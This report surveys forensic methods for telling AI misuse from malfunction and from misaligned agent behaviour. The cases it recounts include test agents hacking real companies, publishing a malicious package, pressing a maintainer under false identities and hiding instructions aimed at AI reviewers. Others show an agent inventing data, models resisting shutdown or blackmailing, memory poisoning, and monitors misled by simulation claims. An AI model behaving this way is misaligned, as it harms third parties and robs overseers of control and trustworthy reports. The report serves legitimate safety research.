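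Anthropic could read what the operators had typed, and concluded from it that people were directing the agent. The operators had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. They also made the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting a network to breaking in, and which data to take. Because this was misuse, Anthropic responded by closing the accounts, warning victims and contacting the authorities over about ten days.

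Anthropic also said, with high confidence, that the operators belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets and the interest in intelligence fit that attribution, but Anthropic published little of the evidence behind it. Security researchers complained that its report contained no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could check. Some also questioned how autonomous the agent had been, and Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented credentials that didn't work.

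The missing indicators weaken the attribution to China much more than the finding of misuse. Prompts are good evidence that somebody gave orders, but they reveal little about who employs that person. Anthropic hardly needed to know the employer, since it would have closed the accounts of criminals too. A government deciding whether to retaliate would have needed much more evidence.

### Anthropic's first diagnosis of its own tests

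After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, it began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, involving intrusions that nobody had ordered. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of publication had not noticed the intrusions.

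All three incidents happened in exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the model had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was making no progress against its fictional target when it found a real company with nearly the same name. It broke into that company's systems in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

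The second involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had read that the fictional company's staff would install a Python package that did not yet exist, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Registering required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model tried and failed to find money for a phone number, but eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package captured the company's credentials, which the model used to get further into its systems.

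In the third, an unreleased research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. It later identified the company as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

Anthropic judged that these incidents were closer to a failure of set-up and operation than to an alignment failure. It based this not only on the models' talk of a simulation but also on the fact that they had been misinformed about the internet and had stuck to the assigned task, and that the newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) similarly said both companies' incidents suggested that the models were finishing their tests and had no independent goals.

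The July report already contained some of the evidence against this diagnosis. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because it took the system date, which was in 2026, as proof that the situation was staged. Anthropic noticed this and said that the model's efforts fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed. Anthropic also admitted that the line between the two kinds of failure was not sharp.

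Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, revised the first diagnosis after about a month, adding two alignment problems to the security failure. An automatically written entry in the OECD's public incident database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, still attributed the intrusions to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments.

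### The experiments that changed the diagnosis

Anthropic published its full reassessment on 9 September and reported two kinds of misalignment. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working at a task even when that could do harm. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements.

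Researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet. They showed fresh copies of the model the results of its original commands, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. It could evidently tell the difference, but it rarely did so once it was carrying out a plan.

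The researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on the malicious package, the model acknowledged that they might up to 88% of the time, but by the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. If the model had been honestly mistaken, it would more naturally have acknowledged the risk more often as signs of the real internet accumulated. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

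In the most informative experiments, researchers cut off a recorded run at a chosen step and edited the evidence the model had just seen. They then let the model continue from there many times and counted what it did next.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package | Added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details | Went ahead about 45% of the time, much as it did without them |
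| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never pursued the upload by its original route |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Added a record showing that the company was years old | Engaged with it 67% of the time, against 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Engaged with it 23% of the time, almost always only to read |
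| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | Never engaged with it |
| Research model, on recognising a real company | Replaced the company's name with an invented one | Never stopped, against 5.5% without the change |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Always stopped |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. With the added signs, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model attacked about as often as before. If a false belief had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. The second row is the best remaining evidence for the diagnosis, because certainty that the target was real did stop the model, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.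 The belief therefore mattered somewhat, but the experiments contradict the idea that Mythos 5 would have held back if it had seen a serious chance of harming someone.

Opus 4.7 instead assumed that a system it could reach from the exercise must be part of the exercise. When the researchers asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. It also answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to be there, but when the researchers then asked who had authorised it, it always acknowledged that nobody had. Of these cases, this is the closest to a plain malfunction. A prompt that listed the permitted targets might well have prevented it, though a careful model would have asked which targets were permitted.

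One of Anthropic's main reasons for optimism in July was that the research model had decided to stop. In replays from the same moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky, though Anthropic could not tell whether the model would have stopped later. When researchers added an instruction that let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target, which suggests that much of the trouble came from giving the model an impossible task without an option to quit.

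The fourth incident, which the September assessment disclosed for the first time, suggests the same conclusion. Anthropic's July search had missed it, and staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's set-up. It tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it got into a stranger's machine, found a password in a file, took administrator access and read one person's personal information. The model never wrote that it was in a simulation, but 87% of its reasoning passages described the machines as part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others and considers it less worrying. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further incident as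 serious.

These experiments are limited because an edited replay starts from a history in which the model has often already behaved badly, and because another AI model graded most of the results. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, these tools picked up a signal that the surroundings were real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false output. The comparisons between edited and unedited replays are more trustworthy, because a badly calibrated grader would probably distort both in the same way.

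The revised diagnosis is still milder than the phrase "adversarial AI action" may suggest. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. However, this is Anthropic's judgement of its own models. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information.

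### What the first diagnosis would have left unrepaired

If Anthropic had kept to its July explanation, the natural fix would have been to close the network and write clearer prompts. The company believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but some of the faults it found in September were outside the test environment.

When researchers ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor that reviews agents' work after the fact, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the transcript included the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With that reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning that misled Anthropic's investigators in July would therefore have misled its monitor too. Investigators who accepted the simulation explanation would have had no reason to run this test.

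Training may also have contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot proceed. Staff found the other version more usable, and the company released it, a choice it now calls a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1, while a comparison version with more of this practice averaged about 2.8. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, so this choice was a contributing factor at most.

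The behaviour also appeared outside hacking exercises, so repairing the hacking range would not have prevented all of it. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks that Mythos 5 could not complete within its sandbox, it tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs. In simulated versions of the faulty hacking exercise, it did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the behaviour and the models correctly identified their surroundings as fake.

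### The UK tests, where the internet was open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests from 25 to 28 July, before Anthropic had published anything. AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. Because the internet access was intentional, a repeat of the same behaviour could not be blamed on a connection left open by accident.

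Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July. According to Out-Law, AISI ended the tests and quarantined the environments. Those steps would also have been sensible against a human intruder. AISI's investigators then found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

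XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) breaks the actions down by model. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two across 35 runs, and the five remaining models took none in 44 runs combined. If the models faced similar tasks, a difference this large must come partly from the models.

Faulty instructions may be an innocent explanation for some of the behaviour. Some instructions prohibited using the network that the intended solution needed, which left the agent with no permitted way to succeed. In seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with these instructions, the agent attacked the forbidden route. This high rate fits Anthropic's finding about impossible tasks. But the agent did not attack it in the other three runs, and Lemieux and Abouzeid note AISI's observation that some agents took unsanctioned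 actions even with correct instructions. Another fault in the set-up was that AISI had not explicitly forbidden the agents to use the internet or manipulate people. The Record quotes AISI's acknowledgement that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

Faulty instructions are also a better explanation for Mythos 5's search for another way in than for its conduct in the most serious run, when it used false identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. XenoSpectrum reports that the model first tried permitted methods. It then decided, without properly checking, that its target got software from a certain GitHub project, and used an anonymising network to get past the site's sign-up checks. When a reviewer found the malicious code, the model called it an honest mistake, appeared to correct it, then tried to put the code back. It continued until it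 ran out of its allowance of text. In other runs, it hid instructions intended to steer any AI system that reviewed its code. Anthropic had found no concealment in its own four incidents, so the British case is worse in this respect.

In October, AISI published its own study of the model's motives, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its victims were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These findings are hard to reconcile with an honest mistake, and they support Anthropic's September diagnosis with separate experiments. The researchers saw similar but less prominent results in other developers' models. They recommend that evaluators treat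 such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day. According to XenoSpectrum, both organisations found that newer models behaved much better, but they disagree about the reason. Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. If they did recognise it, the improvement might not carry over to real systems, and a responder should not treat a newer model's good test results as strong evidence that it is not at fault.

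### Public traces and a hidden operator

Anthropic and AISI could read their agents' transcripts, but Transluce, which discovered the probing of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, had only public scanning records. These showed which addresses the agent had requested and when, but not the task it had been given.

The order of the requests was still informative. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe three such episodes between 25 May and 21 June 2026, the other two involving a university's digital library and Data USA, an American statistics site. In each one, an agent failed to get data by ordinary means and then tried to exploit the site. The Australian agent ended up with the public file it had wanted, which suggests it was after data and had little interest in the agency itself. A human spy would not have needed to attack a government server for a file that anyone could download. But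 the agency's security team would have seen an attempted exploit followed by a visit to a server not yet in public use, and could reasonably have suspected a hostile state.

Transluce linked two of the three episodes to the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion, based on shared targets, tactics and timing. It also found the same pattern as early as 6 March. It considers this consistent with agents having learned the habit over successive training runs, but says the traces do not prove it. Only the developer's training records could show whether the agents learned it that way.

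A dispute over why an AI agent published a blog post in February 2026 was harder to resolve, even though the harm was visible. The post attacked Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, after he closed the agent's proposed change to the library. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for running one's own agents, and its operator was anonymous. If the operator had told it to retaliate, this was misuse, and the remedy was to find that person. If the agent had decided to attack on its own, other maintainers could expect the same from similar agents whose operators meant no harm.

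The operator later came forward, but the cause remains uncertain. Someone who had ordered a personal attack would have good reason to blame the software, and the operator presumably had the instructions and logs that could confirm or refute the story. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate their confidence as low both that an autonomous agent was responsible and in any explanation of why. This incident is the only entry in their table with a low confidence rating for the actor.

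### What 18 coded incidents show about actor and cause

The same table covers 18 incidents in 16 rows. The ratings for the actor are mostly high, but those for the cause are low in eight rows, medium in seven and high in one. The two researchers coded the incidents separately before settling their differences, so the ratings reflect more than one person's judgment.

Some cases received low ratings even though the developer had complete records. In May 2026, an OpenAI model could not get county earnings figures from a website, so it searched GitHub for leaked access keys and logged in with one. When that also failed to get the figures, it invented nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart. Nobody disputes which model did this, but it could have been cheating in a way that training had rewarded or reacting to a blocked task. Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that the records fit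 both explanations equally well. Telling them apart would require comparing the model's behavior on blocked and solvable tasks under the same safeguards.

The ratings are also coarse. Anthropic's four incidents share a single row, with certainty about the cause rated "medium (revised)", although the experiments suggest different causes in different models. A responder could not tell from that rating whether to rewrite the prompt, as for Opus 4.7, or retrain the model, as for Mythos 5.

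The table also can't show how common any of this is. It contains only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and only AISI reported how many runs had gone without trouble. The undercount could be large, because the monitors in two of the OpenAI cases checked only 20% of samples and Anthropic's first search missed one incident in four. Because the researchers left out human-directed misuse, the table also omits the 2025 espionage campaign and any case in which investigators first blamed an agent and later found that a person had directed it. The coding therefore can't be used to estimate how often responders make that mistake.

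## Forensic tests that separate the causes

The quickest forensic tests mostly identify the actor. Tests that find the cause take longer and usually require the developer's help, which explains much of the gap between Lemieux and Abouzeid's actor ratings and their cause ratings.

The table lists six tests in roughly the order responders can run them. The times are estimates, guided by the incidents of 2026. Each result is a clue to weigh by its likelihood ratio.

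| Test | What it separates | Who has access | Time | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match credentials and infrastructure | One actor from another | Victim and developer, each with part of the records | Hours, once they compare records | Hacked servers used as relays; planted evidence |
| Trace who launched and paid for the agent | Misuse from an attack nobody ordered | Developer or hosting company; police with a court order | Hours for the company; weeks through the courts | Stolen accounts; models on private machines |
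| Check inputs for planted instructions | A hijacked agent from a faulty or misaligned one | Whoever runs the agent | Hours to days | Planted text that looks genuine; inputs nobody logged |
| Compare the model with a known good copy | Tampering or a bad update from a flaw the model already had | Whoever holds the weights | Minutes to compare files; days to compare behaviour | The same flaw in the good copy |
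| Read reasoning traces | An honest mistake from a knowing breach | Developer; sometimes whoever runs the agent | Hours for one trace; days for thousands | Traces that do not reflect what drives the behaviour |
| Rerun the task with one condition changed | A condition that caused the behaviour from one that was merely present | Whoever has the same model version and inputs | Days to weeks | A model that recognises the test; two changes made at once |

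### Records and accounts

Comparing stolen credentials was enough to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI's agents, but it provided no information about why they had attacked.

The account that launched the agent is often the next lead. A developer can look up who opened it, how they paid and what they typed. The prompts are the most useful of these records because they can show whether the customer asked for what the agent did. For example, an agent might break into a system when the customer had asked only for a summary of sales figures. Payment records can point to the wrong person if someone stole the account, and an open-weight model on a private server may have no account behind it. Agents also sometimes open accounts themselves, as Claude Mythos 5 did with an email provider during one of Anthropic's tests. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record how an agent got access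 to each tool, including whether it used someone's credentials or created its own account.

### Planted instructions in an agent's memory

Responders checking for planted instructions have to look beyond the latest prompt, because an agent may also have read emails, web pages, documents or notes saved in an earlier session.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, studied a case in which this check is easy to skip. They built a chain of three AI agents that wrote executive reports using a shared store of documents. They then added a document to the store that looked like company policy and led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that privacy rules prohibit. They tested 70 such documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records, alongside 90 genuine ones. Sixty-five of the 70 changed what the agents wrote without setting off either of two specialised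 safety filters. A company that saw only the reports might blame the model and retrain it, but the violation would return because the document would still be in the store.

The researchers gave the logs of 64 harmful cases to three existing methods for automatically finding the cause of an agent's failure. One method attributed all 64 cases to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The paper's abstract says that "the attribution system" identified the model as the cause every time, which is true of only one of the three. The paper also counts "ambiguous" as a wrong answer, on the grounds that a company would then retrain the model by default. A careful investigator could equally treat that result as a reason to search the memory.

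Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that auditing the model alone can't distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model, since either could produce the same logs. In 59 of the 65 cases, however, the agent cited the planted document as its authority in its reasoning, so anyone reading the trace would know which document to check. They would still need to find out where it came from, but the store kept no record of who had uploaded each document.

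A test that did work was to remove documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and rerun the task after each removal. If the violation stopped, the last document removed was the cause. This found the planted document in 21 of 24 cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases. In the other three, one model kept producing patient identifiers after the document was gone, because it was following the pattern of earlier reports saved in the store. These results come from small models in a laboratory system, and the same team designed both the attack and the test. But planting also happens outside the laboratory. Ahad and colleagues cite a Microsoft finding that 31 companies had planted entries in the memories of AI assistants.

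Finding a suspicious memory entry doesn't prove that it caused the behaviour. *MemForm* (2026) examined the memories that one model formed under four kinds of poisoning attack. Depending on the attack, between 59% and 69% of the memories supported the behaviour the attacker wanted. Such memories tended to occur alongside the bad behaviour, but *MemForm* does not claim that they caused it.

Comparing the same case with and without the memory entry is more convincing. In a medical example from *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a malicious agent made a false claim about which drug to avoid in heart disease. The other agents rejected the claim and the team kept the right answer when there was no poisoned entry in memory. With the entry present, one of them acknowledged that the drug in the correct answer was dangerous but still chose the wrong answer.

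Removing the entry may not end the incident either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that update their own memories and tools, and finds little evidence on how to repair material derived from a bad entry, such as summaries or saved procedures. A planted entry can also lie dormant for several sessions, so a week without problems after the clean-up is weak evidence that the cause is gone.

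### Comparing the model and searching for a hidden objective

If the inputs look clean, someone may have altered the model. Whoever holds the weights can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and compare it with the hash of a copy known to be good. Matching hashes rule out tampering with the weights, but both copies may have the same flaw. A company that rents the model can't run this check, and often can't tell whether the developer has updated the model since the incident.

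Finding a flaw that was there from the start is much harder. In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective, without telling them the objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams with access to the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed despite extensive efforts. Most victims of an AI incident would have no more access than the fourth team.

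Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI investigator, which found the objective in 13% of attempts, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The investigator tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, as Rid and Buchanan also saw human investigators do. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the investigator's ability, since Anthropic had used the same problem while developing it.

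A larger test was less encouraging about access to a model's internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%, but it helped little with the models that were best at not confessing. Tools that read or changed the models' internal activity mostly did worse, and one meant to make the models more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

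The two results may be compatible. The successful teams in 2025 had the training data as well as the weights, and Anthropic's follow-up found that searching this data was important to solving the problem. The investigator in AuditBench didn't have the training data. If a responder can make only one request of a developer, the training data may therefore be more useful than the weights.

Both exercises are also easier than a real incident in that the investigators knew there was something to find. A success rate of 58% doesn't show how often the same investigator would "discover" a hidden objective in an ordinary model, and a responder would need to know that before concluding that a model has one.

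### Reading reasoning traces

Reasoning traces are the most direct evidence of whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule, but it is easy to read too much into them, as Anthropic did in July 2026 when it accepted its models' statements that they were in a simulation. A trace may also contain little evidence. In six of the 65 memory cases, the agent followed the planted document without mentioning it.

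Traces are more reliable for generating hypotheses than for proving them. If a trace suggests that an agent misunderstood its instructions, investigators can correct the instructions and see whether the behaviour stops. The best-known dispute about an AI system's motives depended on an experiment of this kind.

### Rerunning the task, and the shutdown dispute

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. Its researchers later tested thirteen models in over 100,000 trials, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Partway through the problems, a message warned the model that asking for the next one would shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that three of the most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut this to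 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown came before everything else.

*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind, examined whether the models were protecting themselves or were unsure which of two instructions to follow. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that when it failed to comply, it was trying to complete the maths or save its progress. The reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The researchers then varied the conditions and ran each one 1,000 times.

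| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice appeared | 7% |
| That it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over the maths, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the maths | 100% |

The 7% is partly due to strict scoring, which counted even looking at a file before complying as a failure. The clearer instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs of each model.

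The fourth row is the strongest evidence against a survival drive, because a model with one should have resisted most when it was about to be wiped. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the behaviour was closer to an accident than to misalignment, though they did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. The new instructions in their experiment clarified both the priority and the method of complying, so we can't tell from the result which of the two mattered. Investigators should avoid this flaw in their own tests.

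If a behaviour never occurs in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 30 of 10,000 agents running at once would show it.

Critics objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing. In the discussion below the post, one reader argued that a model that blocks its shutdown to finish a task is doing what safety researchers fear, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the model keeps running. On this view, a clearer instruction fixes one case but doesn't change the model's underlying reasoning. The reply was that a goal taken from instructions is much easier to control than one the model carries from task to task.

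The two sides were fairly close on the facts, since both attributed the resistance mostly to finishing the task. For responders, their disagreement matters more for repair than for containment. A model that sabotages its own shutdown has resisted people in pursuit of a goal, even one as minor as finishing a maths quiz, and responders have to stop it. Afterwards, the developer could correct the instruction if its ambiguity caused the resistance, but would have to retrain or withdraw a model that resisted for reasons of its own.

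Other evidence for self-preservation is hard to interpret for similar reasons. *The Law of Stop* describes an Anthropic experiment in which leading models, threatened with decommissioning in a simulated company, blackmailed an executive in 79% to 96% of runs. A reader of the DeepMind post pointed out that most models still did this without an assigned goal. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the scenario made harmful action the model's only way to preserve its goal. It rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive and says this evidence can't yet be separated from the effects of the test scenarios.

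A later study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of confusion directly. It inserted stop requests into records of agents at work and gave the agents a way to check that a request really came from their operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the agents failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the type of task. In smaller runs without the check, failure rates mostly rose. On one set of command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5's rate rose from 0% to 23% and Qwen 3.8 27B's from 11.7% to 47.5%, although DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell slightly.

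Ignoring an unverified order can be sensible. When researchers hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one. Ignoring a stop message is therefore weak evidence of an agent's hostility unless the agent could confirm who sent it. A responder who needs to stop an agent at once should do so externally instead of asking it.

But doubt about the sender can't explain every failure to comply. In tests built from real programming sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these agents said they wanted to finish their work first, though Biyani and colleagues caution that these statements don't establish the motive.

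Reruns can mislead if the model recognises them as tests. Anthropic measured how often an AI judge mistook a simulated session for a real one. Giving the simulator real prompts, tools and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in scenarios that tempted the model to cheat. In very high-stakes scenarios, the task itself revealed that the session was a test. Responders have an advantage because they can restart from the actual record of the incident, as Anthropic did with its own. But they need the same model version, which containment may have made unavailable.

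### What each level of access allows

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) organises an investigation by how much the investigator can access. Full (white-box) access covers the AI model's weights, its training data and the developer's records of how it was built. Partial (grey-box) access covers a deployed system's logs, prompts, stored documents and tool records, but not the AI model itself. Outside (black-box) access covers only the system's inputs and outputs. The paper's process model divides the work into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and describes what is possible in each phase at each level of access.

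In one hypothetical case, a financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document, a planted instruction, a model update or weak checks on transactions.

| Phase | Model provider (full access) | Financial firm (partial access) | Regulator (outside only) |
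|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data and settings | Logs, prompts, stored documents, tool and policy-check records | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
| Preservation | Signs and stores the weights and data | Freezes the document store and timestamps its records | Keeps transcripts, then learns that the model has been updated |
| Analysis | Links the steering to poisoned training examples | Finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and that the policy checks ran as configured | Shows a pattern of harm but cannot separate a bad model from bad inputs |
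| Confidence in the finding | High | Medium | Low |

The firm then files a report that gives a separate confidence level for each claim. It has high confidence that the training was poisoned and medium confidence in its account of how the behaviour reached clients. It has low confidence in what outsiders observed because the model has since changed.

The firm's most useful result was that the suspect document was not enough to produce the behaviour. This moved suspicion towards the model, even though the firm had not seen the weights. But the high-confidence finding depends entirely on the provider, which in this story incriminates itself. A provider that expected a lawsuit might search less thoroughly, and neither the firm nor the regulator could check whether it had.

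Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how fast it disappears. The contents of the processor's memory go first, often within a single request. The full text given to the model goes next and is usually lost unless someone logged it. Network traffic and the host machine's working memory follow. Logs and document stores last longer, and weights and training data last longest. This durable evidence is often the best guide to the cause, but the victim can seldom reach it. Investigators should therefore start with the shortest-lived evidence they can reach, even if more informative evidence exists elsewhere.

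To deal with silent updates, they propose that providers issue a verifiable, timestamped record of the model version, settings and documents that produced a given output. No standard for such records exists yet. They describe their process as an initial framework that nobody has evaluated on a set of real investigations.

The process model's list of possible causes has no entry for a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it, a gap that matters for adversarial AI action. The list covers poisoning, tampering, planted instructions, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), drift in behaviour, compromised suppliers, and harmful output from a model that is working as intended. An investigator using it after the Hugging Face intrusion would have found no entry that properly fit what the agents did.

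### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell and colleagues' framework for agent incidents leaves room for such a model because it is designed to identify contributing factors instead of a single cause. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an unclear request, excessive permissions or a web page with hidden commands. An agent makes a cognitive error when it overlooks or misunderstands something, chooses badly or carries out a sound choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

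Most incidents involve a contextual factor, a system factor and a cognitive error. In EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the malicious email was the contextual factor and the lack of an effective filter was the system factor. The cognitive error is unknown because the public record doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a trusted request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

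The most useful part of the framework for telling a malfunction from adversarial AI action is its distinction between errors of understanding and errors of decision. An agent makes an error of understanding if it attacks a real target without realising the target is real, and an error of decision if it realises this and attacks anyway. Anthropic revised its diagnosis of its own incidents, moving some of the blame from errors of understanding to errors of decision.

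The framework also links each type of factor to the records that help test it. User prompts and outside documents help test contextual explanations, while change logs and records from the surrounding software help test system ones. Reasoning traces and records of the agent's actions are relevant to all three types, so losing them would harm the investigation most. Finding a factor doesn't by itself identify the category of incident, because an agent can have excessive permissions whether a bug, an attacker or its own goal led it to use them.

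### Investigating AI with AI

A large incident produces more evidence than people can read. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. The same model had powered some of the agents in the attack.

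They could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied or deliberately gave a misleading picture. They saw no specific case of lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed one. They also worried that reading the attackers' messages could make the analyst more inclined to collude with them.

Ordinary errors were easier to find. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One described an attempt to slip a malicious change into Hugging Face's code but did not make clear that it was malicious. A second opinion from a similar agent is evidently not an independent check. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because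 other agents had approved the change.

These weaknesses affect the finding about motive, which relied partly on AI classification. A bias towards charitable readings would make the agents look more interested in understanding the scorer, and less interested in deceiving anyone, than they were.

The best safeguards in the investigation didn't depend on the analyst's honesty. The researchers picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. Because the board and the transcripts were separate records, this tested whether the transcripts were complete. The researchers concluded that agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also checked their reconstructed timeline against 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI and read selected passages themselves. The reading was a limited check because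 the AI had chosen many of the passages and they were hard to understand out of context.

At modest extra expense, investigators could use a model from a developer with no part in the incident as the analyst, or use several such models and look closely at the cases where they disagree. People could read a random sample of transcripts before seeing any AI summary. Investigators could also mix in transcripts they already know how to interpret correctly, as auditing exercises do with implanted behaviours, to measure how often the analyst gets them wrong. They should keep the original transcripts on storage that neither the suspect agents nor the analysts can alter, so that another team can repeat the work.

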